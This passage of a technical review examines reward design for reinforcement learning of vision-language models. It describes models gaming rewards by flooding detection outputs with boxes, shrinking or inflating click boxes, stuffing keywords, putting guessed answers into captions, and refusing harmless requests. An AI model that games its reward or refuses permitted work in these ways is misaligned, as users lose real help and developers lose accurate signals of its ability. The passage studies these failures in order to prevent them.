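Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had to find the target from a relation during training. They replaced the discovery questions with find-and-bind questions and kept the probe. After 30 steps, discovery accuracy was only 0.042 lower on average, and the 95% interval over three seeds included zero. The model could apparently combine naming the lowest point with reading a named point. The exact wording of the question therefore seems to matter less than whether the answer requires the image.

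### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate plots would be a poor way to build a general model. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the plots with ViRL39K questions, holding the total at 240 prompts per step for 30 steps. This table gives the change in discovery accuracy on 20-point scenes and the accuracy on 4,239 ViRL39K questions that they had kept out of training:

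| Share of constructed questions | Change in discovery | ViRL39K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.509 |
| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| One third | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | +0.270 | 0.522 |
| All | +0.330 | 0.419 |

Training on one third constructed data gave 83% of the full gain in discovery and kept accuracy on ordinary questions at about the untrained level on ViRL39K, MathVista and BLINK. However, ViRL39K accuracy rose by only 0.010, compared with 0.039 under ordinary training.

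Training on constructed data alone lowered ViRL39K accuracy by 0.090. Almost all of that loss came from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.325. Accuracy on numeric and free-text questions stayed within 0.05 of the other runs. The coordinate questions never offer answer options, so the model may have become worse at choosing among options without becoming worse at interpreting images. If so, including a small number of multiple-choice questions in training might prevent much of the loss, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

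Each mixture had only one training run, so the ranking of the one-third and two-thirds mixtures means little. The main discovery result is better supported, by four seeds at 30 steps and a similar improvement in the 3B model. But all the trained models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, and all the training images that worked are synthetic plots.

The skill also transferred only to similar tasks. Pair accuracy on separately built plots with named points rose from 0.768 to 0.948 in the first run. On marked plots and tables in other formats, neither run changed accuracy by more than 0.053. A second constructed training set, made from three question templates, improved the reading of marked values by 0.15 to 0.23 but did not help models find named points. Training on questions that need the image therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn every visual skill involved. Natural photographs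 pose a further problem, because a developer can't move one object and be sure that nothing else has changed.

### Puzzles made from ordinary images

Puzzles avoid part of that problem. A program can cut up or rotate any photograph and record the correct answer, so no human labels are needed. These tasks are often hard for untrained models. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that models did no better than chance at putting two pieces in order, but solved such puzzles almost perfectly after training.

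Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, used harder versions. They cut images into nine pieces and videos into six clips, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to put them back in order. In a third version, the model ranked six marked points in a scene by distance. A perfect order earned 1 point. A valid but imperfect order earned 0.2 times the share of items in the right place, so three correct pieces out of nine earned 0.067. Without this partial credit, the model did not learn the nine-piece puzzle because it almost never got the whole order right.

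Partial credit allows reward hacking because a model could write the same piece number nine times and be certain of getting one position right. Wu and colleagues prevented this by giving zero reward to any answer that was not a valid ordering. The trick would earn no more than random ordering, which also gets one of nine pieces right on average, but the rule removes a source of reward that doesn't require looking at the image.

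Wu and colleagues also found a shortcut that a blind test would miss. When a program cuts a video into consecutive clips, the last frame of one clip looks almost the same as the first frame of the next, so a model can match these frames without understanding what happens in the video. To prevent this, they removed 5% of the frames from each end of every clip. Their image puzzles have no such gap between pieces, so a model might still match colors and lines along the edges.

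The trained models improved on most of their benchmarks. Training on the image puzzle raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.7% on MMVP, which tests fine visual differences, and from 83.3% to 84.5% on MMBench, a broad test. Training on distances raised scores by 17 points on a closely related depth benchmark but by less than 1 point on a broader test of 3D understanding.

*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared four such tasks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The untrained model averaged 73.0% on MMBench. It reached 80.4% after training to identify how far an image had been rotated, 80.1% after training to locate a patch within an image, and 77.8% after training to solve a four-piece jigsaw. The fourth task, judging whether two altered pictures came from the same original, lowered the score to 69.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the alterations were too mild, so the model could rely on superficial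 similarities. Stronger alterations recovered much of the loss. A task with high visual necessity, like this one, rules out shortcuts in the text, but a model can still succeed by using superficial features of the images without understanding what they show.

### Finding the false detail in a caption

Another approach uses captions to direct the model's attention to details in the image. In *ViCrit*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took human-written captions averaging 196 words and had GPT-4 replace one short phrase in each with a plausible falsehood. The model being trained had to find the false phrase by comparing the caption with the image. A program checked the answer by matching text, which is much easier than judging a whole caption.

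Training raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 50.6% to 53.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 59.8% to 63.2% for the 72B version. The gains extended to charts and mathematics, although most of the training images were photographs.

Under this scoring rule, a model could apparently earn full answer reward by copying the entire caption. Wang and colleagues did not penalize extra words before or after the false phrase, provided that the model copied them exactly from the caption, and they state no length limit. They don't report that models copied whole captions, but anyone who reuses the rule should cap the length of the answer.

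Wang and colleagues' own test of caption errors shows uneven learning. The 7B model's overall accuracy rose from 21.9% to 35.6%, but its accuracy on captions that misquote text in the image fell from 45.6% to 21.5%. For the 72B model, accuracy on misquoted text fell from 54.4% to 25.3%, and accuracy on wrong spatial relations fell from 28.4% to 17.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the declines to an imbalance in the training data. If GPT-4 altered objects and colors more often than signs and positions, a policy could earn more reward by concentrating on the common errors.

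### Do puzzle skills transfer?

Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleCraft*, trained on three puzzles with a method that they first called PC-GRPO. One puzzle asks how far an image has turned, another (PatchFit) asks which patch fills a hole, and the third is a jigsaw. Random guessing earns about 25%, 18% and 26% on them, respectively. They tested each trained 7B model on all three:

| Trained on | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation |
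|---|---|---|---|
| No puzzles | 25.6% | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Jigsaw | 36.7% | 21.7% | 33.9% |
| PatchFit | 17.9% | 62.6% | 51.8% |
| Rotation | 25.6% | 20.9% | 70.8% |
| All three | 36.8% | 48.6% | 83.2% |

Training on one type of puzzle mostly improved performance on that type. Jigsaw training made the model much worse at recognizing rotation, while training on the mixture improved all three skills. Similarly, in the coordinate experiments, training on one narrow task harmed other abilities, and mixing reduced the harm.

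Jeddi and colleagues also weight each question by 4d(1 − d), where d is the group's average reward, multiplied by the square root of a diversity score between 0 and 1. The first factor is largest for questions of medium difficulty, and the second reduces the weight when nearly all the responses give the same answer. For example, suppose one of eight responses to a six-option puzzle is correct. If the other seven all choose B, the weight is about 0.20, but if they spread over the five wrong options as evenly as possible, it is about 0.43. GRPO computes the same advantages in both cases, but the weight favors questions on which the model still gives varied answers.

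Puzzle training introduced another exploit, because a puzzle that requires the image can still reward an answer that contradicts the model's own account of the image. Jeddi and colleagues used a larger model to judge whether the written reasoning in jigsaw responses supported the final answer. Under ordinary GRPO, this consistency rose at first and then fell late in training. Their weighting method reduced the fall but did not prevent it.

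They also retested the earlier models on nine vision benchmarks, asking each to reason before answering. The ViCrit model scored below the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six of them, and its accuracy at locating described objects fell from 72.9% to 63.2%. The Visual Jigsaw model scored above the untrained model on five and below it on four. Wu and colleagues had asked for short answers without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Errors in the benchmarks also make small changes hard to interpret. When Jeddi and colleagues had people answer samples of the questions, their answers differed from the official ones on 9% to 21% of questions.

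Ye and colleagues point out that neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues repeated their training without images. A model trained that way would probably earn little reward on jigsaws. The test would be more informative for false captions, because a model might spot some of GPT-4's replacements from the wording alone, for instance when a later sentence contradicts the altered phrase.

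## Scoring the answer: boxes, labels, refusals and format

A loose scoring rule can reinforce the wrong behavior even when a question can't be answered without the image. A program can check a year read from a bar chart by comparing two strings. Other visual tasks require a list of boxes, a place to click, or a decision about whether to answer. For these, the developer has to choose how much credit to give each kind of imperfect answer, and policies have found answers that score well without being good.

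### Flooding a detection score

In an early case, *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find objects described in words. The prompt lists several descriptions, and the model writes a list of boxes, each with a label. One obvious reward for the answer is mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors.

To compute mean average precision (mAP), a program ranks the boxes by confidence and goes down the list. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps closely enough with a true object that no earlier box has matched. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At each step the program records precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve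 of precision against recall, and mAP averages it over labels and usually over several overlap thresholds.

Suppose an image contains two dogs, and the model lists two correct boxes followed by twenty wrong ones. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After the second, both are 1. By the last box, precision has fallen to 2/22, or 0.09, but recall is still 1, so the drop doesn't reduce the area under the precision-recall curve. The average precision is 1, the same as without the twenty wrong boxes.

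Extra boxes can even raise the score. If the model has found only one of two dogs, its average precision is 0.5. If it then adds twenty guesses and the tenth lands on the other dog, precision at that point is 2/11, or 0.18, so average precision rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.59.

The wrong boxes are harmless only if they rank below the correct ones. A dedicated detector gives each box a confidence, but Shen and colleagues set every confidence to 1 when computing the score, so all the boxes tie. If the scoring program keeps tied boxes in the order the model wrote them, the model can make its guesses harmless just by writing them after its best boxes.

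*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) used average recall as a reward and raised it from about 54% to 68%. Recall alone does not penalize wrong boxes. Average precision looked safe because, as the paper noted, it penalizes several boxes around one object, but it does so only when a correct box comes later in the ranking.

Shen and colleagues found a second weakness in the official scoring program for COCO, a standard detection dataset. The program skips any category absent from the image. The training prompts in their study mixed descriptions of objects in the picture with one to three descriptions from other pictures. If a prompt asks for dogs, umbrellas and bicycles but the image has only dogs, boxes labeled "umbrella" or "bicycle" do not lower the score. The policy learned to report every category in the prompt, and its responses grew much longer during training, especially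 in runs without a KL penalty. In one example, it wrote many boxes with identical coordinates and still earned a fairly high reward.

### Charging for extra boxes

Their remedy, called odLength, multiplies the score by a penalty for writing too many boxes:

reward = min(1, L_gt / L_pred) × mAP

Here L_gt is the number of true boxes and L_pred is the number the model wrote, including those for absent categories. In the first example, the multiplier is 2/22, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.09. In the second, reporting one dog earns 0.5 with no penalty, while the twenty guesses reduce the reward to 0.59 × 2/21, or about 0.06. Guessing no longer helps, except that a model that has found one of two dogs can still add one guess without penalty.

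All the trained models below learned from the same dataset. The columns for mAP, precision and recall come from a version of COCO without crowded categories, and OVDEval is a harder benchmark that corrects for inflated average precision:

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| GRPO, AP at one overlap threshold | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
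| GRPO, mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| GRPO, odLength | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |

Training on mAP lowered the model's mAP on the test set. The test prompt asks for all 80 COCO categories, and every category occurs in the full test set, so the scoring program no longer skips the false boxes. Recall did not improve either, which suggests that the extra boxes were mostly repeats and misses. This meets even the strict definition of reward hacking, since the model truly performed worse than it did before training.

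The penalty clearly fixed the flooding, but it is not the only reason for the better scores. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO's own images instead, apparently with the same reward, mAP was only 12.6. The gains on OVDEval are uneven. The score for finding celebrities rose from 13.2 to 55.0, but supervised fine-tuning also raised it to 50.4. Scores for materials, positions and negated descriptions fell below the untrained model's.

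A penalty on extra boxes may also make a model too cautious. With the same reward, the 32B model's precision rose by 16.8 points but its recall by only 1.1, and the 7B model showed a similar imbalance. The size of the 3B model's precision gain is uncertain because the paper lists its precision as 57.6 in the text and 67.3 in the tables. The test set leaves out categories with more than ten boxes, where caution would do the most harm.

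Later recipes penalize wrong boxes in the score itself. *Artemis* (2025) matches predicted boxes one-to-one with true boxes, then averages three terms for overlap, correct labels and F1. F1 combines precision and recall and, unlike average precision, does not depend on how the boxes are ranked. If a model finds both of two true boxes but adds twenty wrong ones, F1 is 2 × 2 / (22 + 2), or 0.17. Because F1 is only a third of the score, the average is still about 0.72 if the two matched boxes fit perfectly and have the right labels, which explains why *Artemis* also multiplies the result by a penalty on the number of boxes.

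Reinforcement learning can also remove bad boxes that remain after supervised training. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, 20.5% of a model's predictions in dense scenes were large boxes drawn around many objects, and that GRPO reduced this to 3.5%. Deleting these boxes raised the supervised model's F1 from 44.9 to 56.7, but the GRPO model's only from 58.3 to 60.0. GRPO made the model write its own lists of boxes and penalized it for bad ones, whereas supervised training had only shown it correct lists.

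### Box size and clicks on a screen

A related exploit appears when a model learns to use a computer screen. The model is given a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", and must find the right button. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer with a box and compared two rewards. The hit reward is 1 if the center of the predicted box falls inside the true box, and the IoU reward is the overlap between the two boxes.

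Under the hit reward, the boxes shrank. Accuracy, also measured by the center of the box, went up, but overlap fell later in training. Under the IoU reward, the boxes grew, overlap went up and accuracy went down. Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking.

The hit reward depends only on the center, so a tiny box in the middle of a button earns as much as a perfect one. The IoU reward is highest when the boxes match exactly, but it favors large boxes when the model is unsure of the edges. Suppose a button extends from 0 to 100 pixels horizontally and the predicted box has the correct height. A box from 30 to 70 has an IoU of 0.40, and its center is on the button. A box from 0 to 210 earns a higher IoU reward, 100/210 or 0.48, although a click at its center, 105, would land just off the button.

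The shrinking boxes are harmless for an agent that only needs to click, but the growing ones are harmful. The hit reward is exploitable only if someone later uses the box for another purpose, such as cropping the button. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes more extreme cases, in which boxes collapse to a single pixel or cover the entire image. A box over the whole image could not earn much from IoU when the target is small. On a 1280 by 720 pixel screen, its IoU with a 100 by 40 pixel button is 0.004. It earns a high reward only under a rule that checks whether the box covers the target and doesn't penalize the extra area.

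Zhou and colleagues added a third term to keep the boxes at the right size. For each of the four edges, they compute the distance d between the predicted and true positions, as a fraction of the screen's width or height. The term is

R_box = 4 / [1/(1 − d₁) + 1/(1 − d₂) + 1/(1 − d₃) + 1/(1 − d₄)]

The box term is 0.9 if every edge is off by a tenth of the screen and 0.5 if every edge is off by half the screen, so a useless box still gets half the maximum. A model trained on the box term alone did not even learn the output format. The final recipe weights the hit reward at 1, IoU at 0.25 and the box term at 0.125.

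Zhou and colleagues report that adding the box term improved both accuracy and overlap, but they show only training curves from runs on 900 examples. Their final model also used a different prompt and a modified GRPO objective, so its 90.3% score on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for this task, does not isolate the effect of the box term.

A simpler solution is to ask for a point, which has no size to manipulate. *GuirlVG* (2025) compared answer formats for Qwen2.5-VL and got the best results by rewarding the model when its predicted point fell inside the true box. Box answers scored by IoU reached 81.6%, and points scored by distance from the target's center reached 82.7%. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes the same point-in-box reward and found that more finely graded rewards performed about equally well.

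This rule, now standard, has the opposite fault of rejecting some correct answers. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, executed the clicks of three strong models on a live code-hosting site and a live online shop. About one in five rejected clicks on the code-hosting site and one in three in the shop carried out the instruction exactly. For example, a product's picture and title in a shop often link to the same page, but the benchmark accepts a click on only one.

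The fault matters when comparing finished models. On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the benchmark, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the rule understates accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. In 29 recent papers, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points.

The fault seems to do little harm in training. When Yuan and colleagues also rewarded the equivalent clicks, a 3B model showed no stable improvement across three seeds and four test sets, probably because a policy that learns to click the annotated element still earns full reward. The rule can also accept clicks that do nothing, since parts of some boxes are inactive. The three strong models' clicks landed on inactive spots no more often than clicks at the center of the box would, so there is no sign that the models exploited this.

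### When the answer may be a refusal

Boxes and clicks can be scored against a true location. A model's decision to answer or refuse a request is harder to score automatically, and Yao and colleagues' study of reward hacking focuses mainly on that decision. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a request, and had to help if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky. They used a separate set of chart questions as a check on another task.

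The safety questions came from existing benchmarks. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B, labeled them as harmless, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response for each. After supervised fine-tuning on 2,439 examples, every model went through GRPO on 649 harmless and risky questions. The "clean" test set had 320 questions.

Yao and colleagues compared three rewards:

- R1 depends on whether the response contains a refusal phrase and whether the question is risky, but not on what the response says otherwise.
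- R2 adds up to 3 points for using the same words as the reference response.
- R3 adds a check on whether the response mentions what is in the image.

All three subtract 0.01 points per word and 0.3 points for heavy repetition, and add 0.1 points if the response has more than five words. The points for refusing or answering are as follows, with R2's weighting included:

| Request | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
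|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

Yao and colleagues call R1 "outcome-only" and say that it scores only the structure of the output. An ordinary answer reward also depends only on the outcome, but it compares the answer with a stored one. Under R1, any response to a harmless question, even nonsense, gets the same 1.5 points if it avoids the listed refusal phrases. The hacking rates under R1 are therefore weak evidence about models trained to match correct answers.

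R1 also favors refusal. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a request being risky. Refusing gives an average reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p), and answering gives the negative of that, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. In the clean training set, 36% of the questions are risky. A policy that ignored its input would average +0.12 by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering.

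The per-word penalty also favors refusals, because they are short, and it discourages useful answers. Under R1, a helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question scores 0.6 (1.5 − 1.0 + 0.1), while an empty six-word remark scores 1.54. A developer can find incentives like these before training by scoring a few low-effort responses by hand.

### How the study measures hacking

The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that a judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, labels as hacking. The judge receives the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response. Its instructions mainly describe needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers that don't address the question.

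Two other measures compare each response with the one the same model gave before reinforcement learning. The judge scores both responses from 0 to 10. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in score, so a negative value means the responses got worse. The worse rate is the share of questions on which the score fell.

The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among only those questions on which training raised the reward. If the trained model answers ten questions and the judge labels four of its responses as hacking, the hacking rate is 40%. If the reward rose on five of those questions, and three of those five responses were labeled as hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%. A value above the hacking rate means that reward gains are concentrated on bad responses.

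This happened in the 2B and 32B models under both R1 and R2, and Yao and colleagues concluded that training actively creates failures. The measure alone cannot show that, because it leaves out whether the earlier response was also a failure. If a model used to refuse a harmless request in 40 words and now refuses it in 8, its reward rises by 0.32, and the measure counts the old failure as newly rewarded.

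On a harmless question, R1 scores a refusal 3 points lower than an answer. Switching from an answer to a refusal can therefore raise the reward only if the answer was about 300 words longer, and training responses were limited to 256 tokens. So most of the newly rewarded failures under R1 on clean data must be something else, such as curt, generic answers, stock refusals of risky requests, or refusals worded to avoid the listed phrases. The fall in the judge's scores is better evidence that training made the models worse.

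### Hacking by reward and model size

These are the results on clean data. The last two columns compare each R2 model with its own state before reinforcement learning:

| Model | Hacking, R1 | Hacking, R2 | Hacking, R3 with keywords | Change in judge's score, R2 | Worse rate, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
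| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, and R2 reduced hacking at every size. With 320 questions, the margin of error is about ±5 points for a rate near 40% and ±3.5 points for a rate near 12%. The drop from 2B to 32B is therefore real, but the difference between 8B and 32B may be noise. The other measures did not improve steadily with size. The 8B model trained with R2 was on average no better than before training, and its responses got worse on 41.7% of the questions.

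Under R1, the judge's average score fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model. The 32B model's responses got worse on 54.9% of the questions, but the judge labeled only 18.3% as hacking. So more than a third of the responses got worse in ways the judge did not label as hacking. A likely cause is that R1 penalizes each word and does not reward content.

The improvement from R1 to R2 seems to come from the comparison with the reference response. On their own, R2's points for refusing and answering still favor refusal once the probability of risk passes 36%, nearly the same threshold as under R1. But the reference response to a harmless question is a real answer, so a refusal shares few words with it.

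The word comparison also has weaknesses. The credit is 3 times the square root of the share of reference words that the response contains, so matching the first quarter of the words earns as much as matching the other three quarters. Common words such as "the" also count.

The judge may also favor R2. The judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the trained models, and it grades responses against references that Qwen3.5-397B wrote. R2 rewards models for resembling references that Qwen3.5-397B also wrote. Some of the apparent drop in hacking could therefore come from a closer match in wording. Yao and colleagues did not check the judge's labels against human labels on a large scale.

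### Ambiguous requests

In a second set of runs, Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests to both the training and test sets. Under R1, the hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. Under R2, it rose by 3 to 5 percentage points at every size. The largest increase was 9 points, for the 2B model under R3.

The cause seems plain for R1, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it, whatever the image shows. Yao and colleagues conclude more broadly that rewards have blind spots near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, and that training exploits them.

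The changed mix of questions is a simpler explanation for part of the increase. The reference response to an ambiguous request is an answer with a short safety note, so refusing one is always a mistake. In the clean test set, refusing is a mistake on 239 of 320 questions, or 75%. With the ambiguous questions added, it is a mistake on 429 of 512, or 84%. If all hacking occurs on questions that call for an answer, and the rate on those questions stays the same, the new mix alone would raise the 2B model's overall rate under R1 from 42.6% to 47.8%, close to the observed 48.1%.

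The same calculation accounts for about two thirds of the increase at 4B under R1 and 35% to 60% of the increases under R2. The rest may reflect a real effect of ambiguity, but measuring it would require comparing hacking rates on the harmless questions alone.

### Rewarding only the format

When Yao and colleagues rewarded a 2B model only for format, its reward on chart questions rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. They calculated that each unit of reward brought 0.17 units of accuracy with the format reward, and 0.72 to 0.77 with rewards that considered the answer.

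The ratio of 4.7 mostly reflects how rarely the model used the required format at the start. If it had used the format half the time, the reward could have at most doubled. Unsurprisingly, a reward that does not depend on the answer did little for accuracy. More notably, the judge's score for the responses fell during the run, although accuracy rose slightly. A developer who tracked only reward and accuracy would have seen both improve and missed this decline.

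### One fixed phrase and three algorithms

To find out whether the training algorithm matters, Yao and colleagues designed a reward that is as easy to exploit as possible. The exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earns 5 points, whatever the question. Any other response that contains "sorry" or "cannot" earns 1 point, and everything else loses 1 point. Responses over 15 words lose more. They trained models with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO and measured hacking rates on 500 questions:

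| Algorithm | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

The paper's text gives only the range over all model sizes for GRPO and RLOO. Yao and colleagues call GRPO consistently the most resistant and recommend it when the reward may be unreliable. In their own figures, however, DAPO had the lowest rate at 8B, so GRPO was not the most resistant at every size.

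The test also probably does not measure resistance to hacking. Under this reward, the stock refusal is the best possible response, so an algorithm that learns it slowly will show less hacking after a fixed number of steps. At 2B, GRPO was the slowest of the three algorithms to reach a high reward. It might be just as slow to learn from a good reward, which the experiment did not test. RLOO's hacking rate stayed at 67–68% across model sizes, perhaps because its models refused nearly every question and the judge counts a refusal as hacking on about that share of questions.

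The size of the reward probably explains much of the difference between GRPO and RLOO. Suppose one of eight responses uses the exact phrase and earns 5 points, while the other seven each lose 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives that response an advantage of +2.65. RLOO subtracts the average of the other responses and gives it +6. With an ordinary answer reward of 1 or 0, one correct response in eight would still get +2.65 from GRPO but only +1 from RLOO. Dividing by the standard deviation dampens an extreme reward, as Yao and colleagues say, but it also amplifies a small one, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold for the usual rewards between 0 and 1.

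Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's improvement at larger sizes to separate limits on raising and lowering a token's probability, but the settings they list contain a single clipping range of 0.2. The runs may not have used separate limits, which is another reason the DAPO results are hard to explain.

### Checking visual evidence with keywords or a judge

R3 was meant to ensure that a response reflects the image. For the safety questions, Qwen3.5-397B wrote a list of about 19 visible things for each training image. A program then rewarded responses for using words from the list and penalized content words that appeared neither in the list nor in the reference response.

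This made hacking slightly more common than under R2 at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can satisfy the check by naming objects without using them. A response such as "I cannot assist. The image contains knives" gets credit for naming the knives. Naming 5 of 19 listed items earns about 0.38 points, and naming all of them earns 0.75.

The check can also penalize accurate descriptions. If the list contains "couch" and the model writes "sofa", the program counts "sofa" as a hallucination. When a quarter of a response's content words are missing from both sources, the 0.4-point penalty cancels the credit for naming five objects. The model therefore scores higher by using words that are likely to be on the list than by describing the image in its own way.

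Each increase is only 7 to 11 questions out of 320, so no single comparison is convincing, but all four show an increase. The judge's instructions for labeling hacking do not include invented or irrelevant visual details, so the measured increase may consist of generic or overcautious responses rather than the keyword stuffing that Yao and colleagues describe.

On the chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B. During training, it used the image to classify the response's main claims as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% under R2 to 8.5%. They concluded that the verifier's reliability determines whether a reward for visual evidence helps or harms.

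That is plausible, but the experiment changed the task along with the verifier. They report no keyword check on the charts and no judge-based check on the safety questions. Charts may suit evidence checks better because a response has to cite particular values, while a correct refusal may not need to cite anything. The chart model was also trained against the judge model that later measured its hacking rate, so part of the 1.5-point improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. Running both checks on the same questions, with an evaluator from another model family, would show how much of the difference comes from the verifier.

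## Rewarding image descriptions and visual evidence

An answer reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by careful reading, so Yao and colleagues also scored the visual evidence in a response. Other groups have built whole training recipes around scoring evidence. The recipes differ in how they check the evidence and in whether good evidence adds to the reward or is required to get it.

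### Short reasoning on easy questions

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary GRPO on 272,600 questions about charts, documents, diagrams and everyday scenes. The model learned to write very little before answering. One training question asked how many hospitals in Colorado the state or local government owned. The model's entire reasoning trace restated the question with the correct answer, 26, filled in. A harder test question asked how many of eight p-values in a table were below 0.50. The model wrote only that it needed to count them, then answered 3 instead of 4.

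On an easy question, a one-line trace gets the same reward as a detailed one, so GRPO doesn't favor detail. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the image. Their hospital example doesn't support that, because nothing in the question suggests the number 26. The model probably read it from the chart without writing down how. They report no blind test, so their evidence mainly shows that the model learns to write short traces and keeps doing so on questions where listing the values would help.

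Their remedy makes the model write a detailed caption first, then its reasoning, then the answer. The total reward is

R = answer reward + format reward + 0.1 × caption reward

To compute the caption reward, the language-model part of the policy answers the question using the caption but not the image. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
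|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| GRPO | 61.8% | 20.3% | 54.3% | 78.6% |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4% | 24.7% | 66.5% | 84.1% |

In smaller runs on single datasets, most of the improvement over GRPO came from the caption format alone. After training on chart questions, for example, MathVista accuracy was 59.0% with GRPO, 62.6% with the caption format, and 64.6% with both the caption format and the caption reward.

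The KL penalty also has a large effect. The full recipe starts with a penalty weight of 0.04 and lowers it to zero along a cosine curve. When Xia and colleagues kept the weight at 0.04 throughout, the model eventually produced long, meaningless text and scored only 60.9% on MathVista, 1.9 points above GRPO with the same penalty and slightly below the untrained model.

With a constant weight of 0.008, the model learned to exploit the reward by putting a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and leaving the reasoning section empty. This loses little reward, since the maximum total without the caption reward is 2.0 instead of 2.1. The cosine schedule also falls below 0.008 for the last 30% of training, apparently without this problem, so the strong penalty early in the run may be why the model keeps writing captions.

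The gains look smaller in another group's tests. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured 64.8% for Visionary-R1 on MathVista, against 64.7% for a 3B model trained with GRPO. Across six benchmarks, Visionary-R1 averaged 33.6% and the GRPO model 34.8%. Differences in training data and prompts may explain some of the discrepancy.

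### Answering again from the description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use a similar check but give it as much weight as the answer. They trained on 47,000 questions, and each training step works as follows:

1. The model receives the image and question. It writes a description that should contain everything needed to answer, followed by its reasoning and an answer. A correct answer earns the answer reward.
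2. The same model, with its weights unchanged, receives the question and the description but no image. It reasons and answers again. If this second answer is correct, the response earns a visual reward.
3. The training program computes a separate group advantage for each reward, then adds the two losses with equal weight.

Suppose a bar chart of annual sales peaks in 2016. A description stating that sales rose until 2016 and then fell every year lets the model answer correctly in the second pass, without the chart, so it earns the visual reward. The description "The chart shows annual sales" omits the trend, so it can earn the reward only if the model guesses correctly.

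It is unclear how directly this reward trains the description. In the paper's formulas, the visual advantage applies only to the tokens of the second pass, which contain reasoning and an answer but no description. If the training code follows the formulas, the reward mainly teaches the model to reason from text. The 7B model's scores on MATH-500, a set of text-only mathematics problems, are consistent with this. It scored 68.2% after answer-only training and 70.8% with the visual reward.

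Compared with answer-only training on the same data, Li and colleagues' method raised the average over seven benchmarks from 47.1% to 48.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 50.7% to 52.2% for the 7B version, and from 46.0% to 49.5% for MiMo-VL-7B. Twenty training steps took about 13 hours, up from 10.5 with answer-only training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method also scored higher than GRPO on the 3B model (37.2% against 34.8%), but it scored lower on the 7B model (42.1% against 44.2%).

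### A description that contains the answer

A model can earn the visual reward without reading the chart. It can guess 2019 from the wording of the question and write "sales were highest in 2019" as its description. The second pass copies the year from the description, so the response earns both rewards whenever the guess is right. The visual reward then duplicates the answer reward and gives no information about whether the model read the chart.

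Stating the answer can even earn a higher reward than an honest description. Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time with the image, but its honest descriptions leave out details, so the second pass succeeds only 60% of the time. Putting the answer in the description raises the second pass's success rate to 70% without improving the model's perception.

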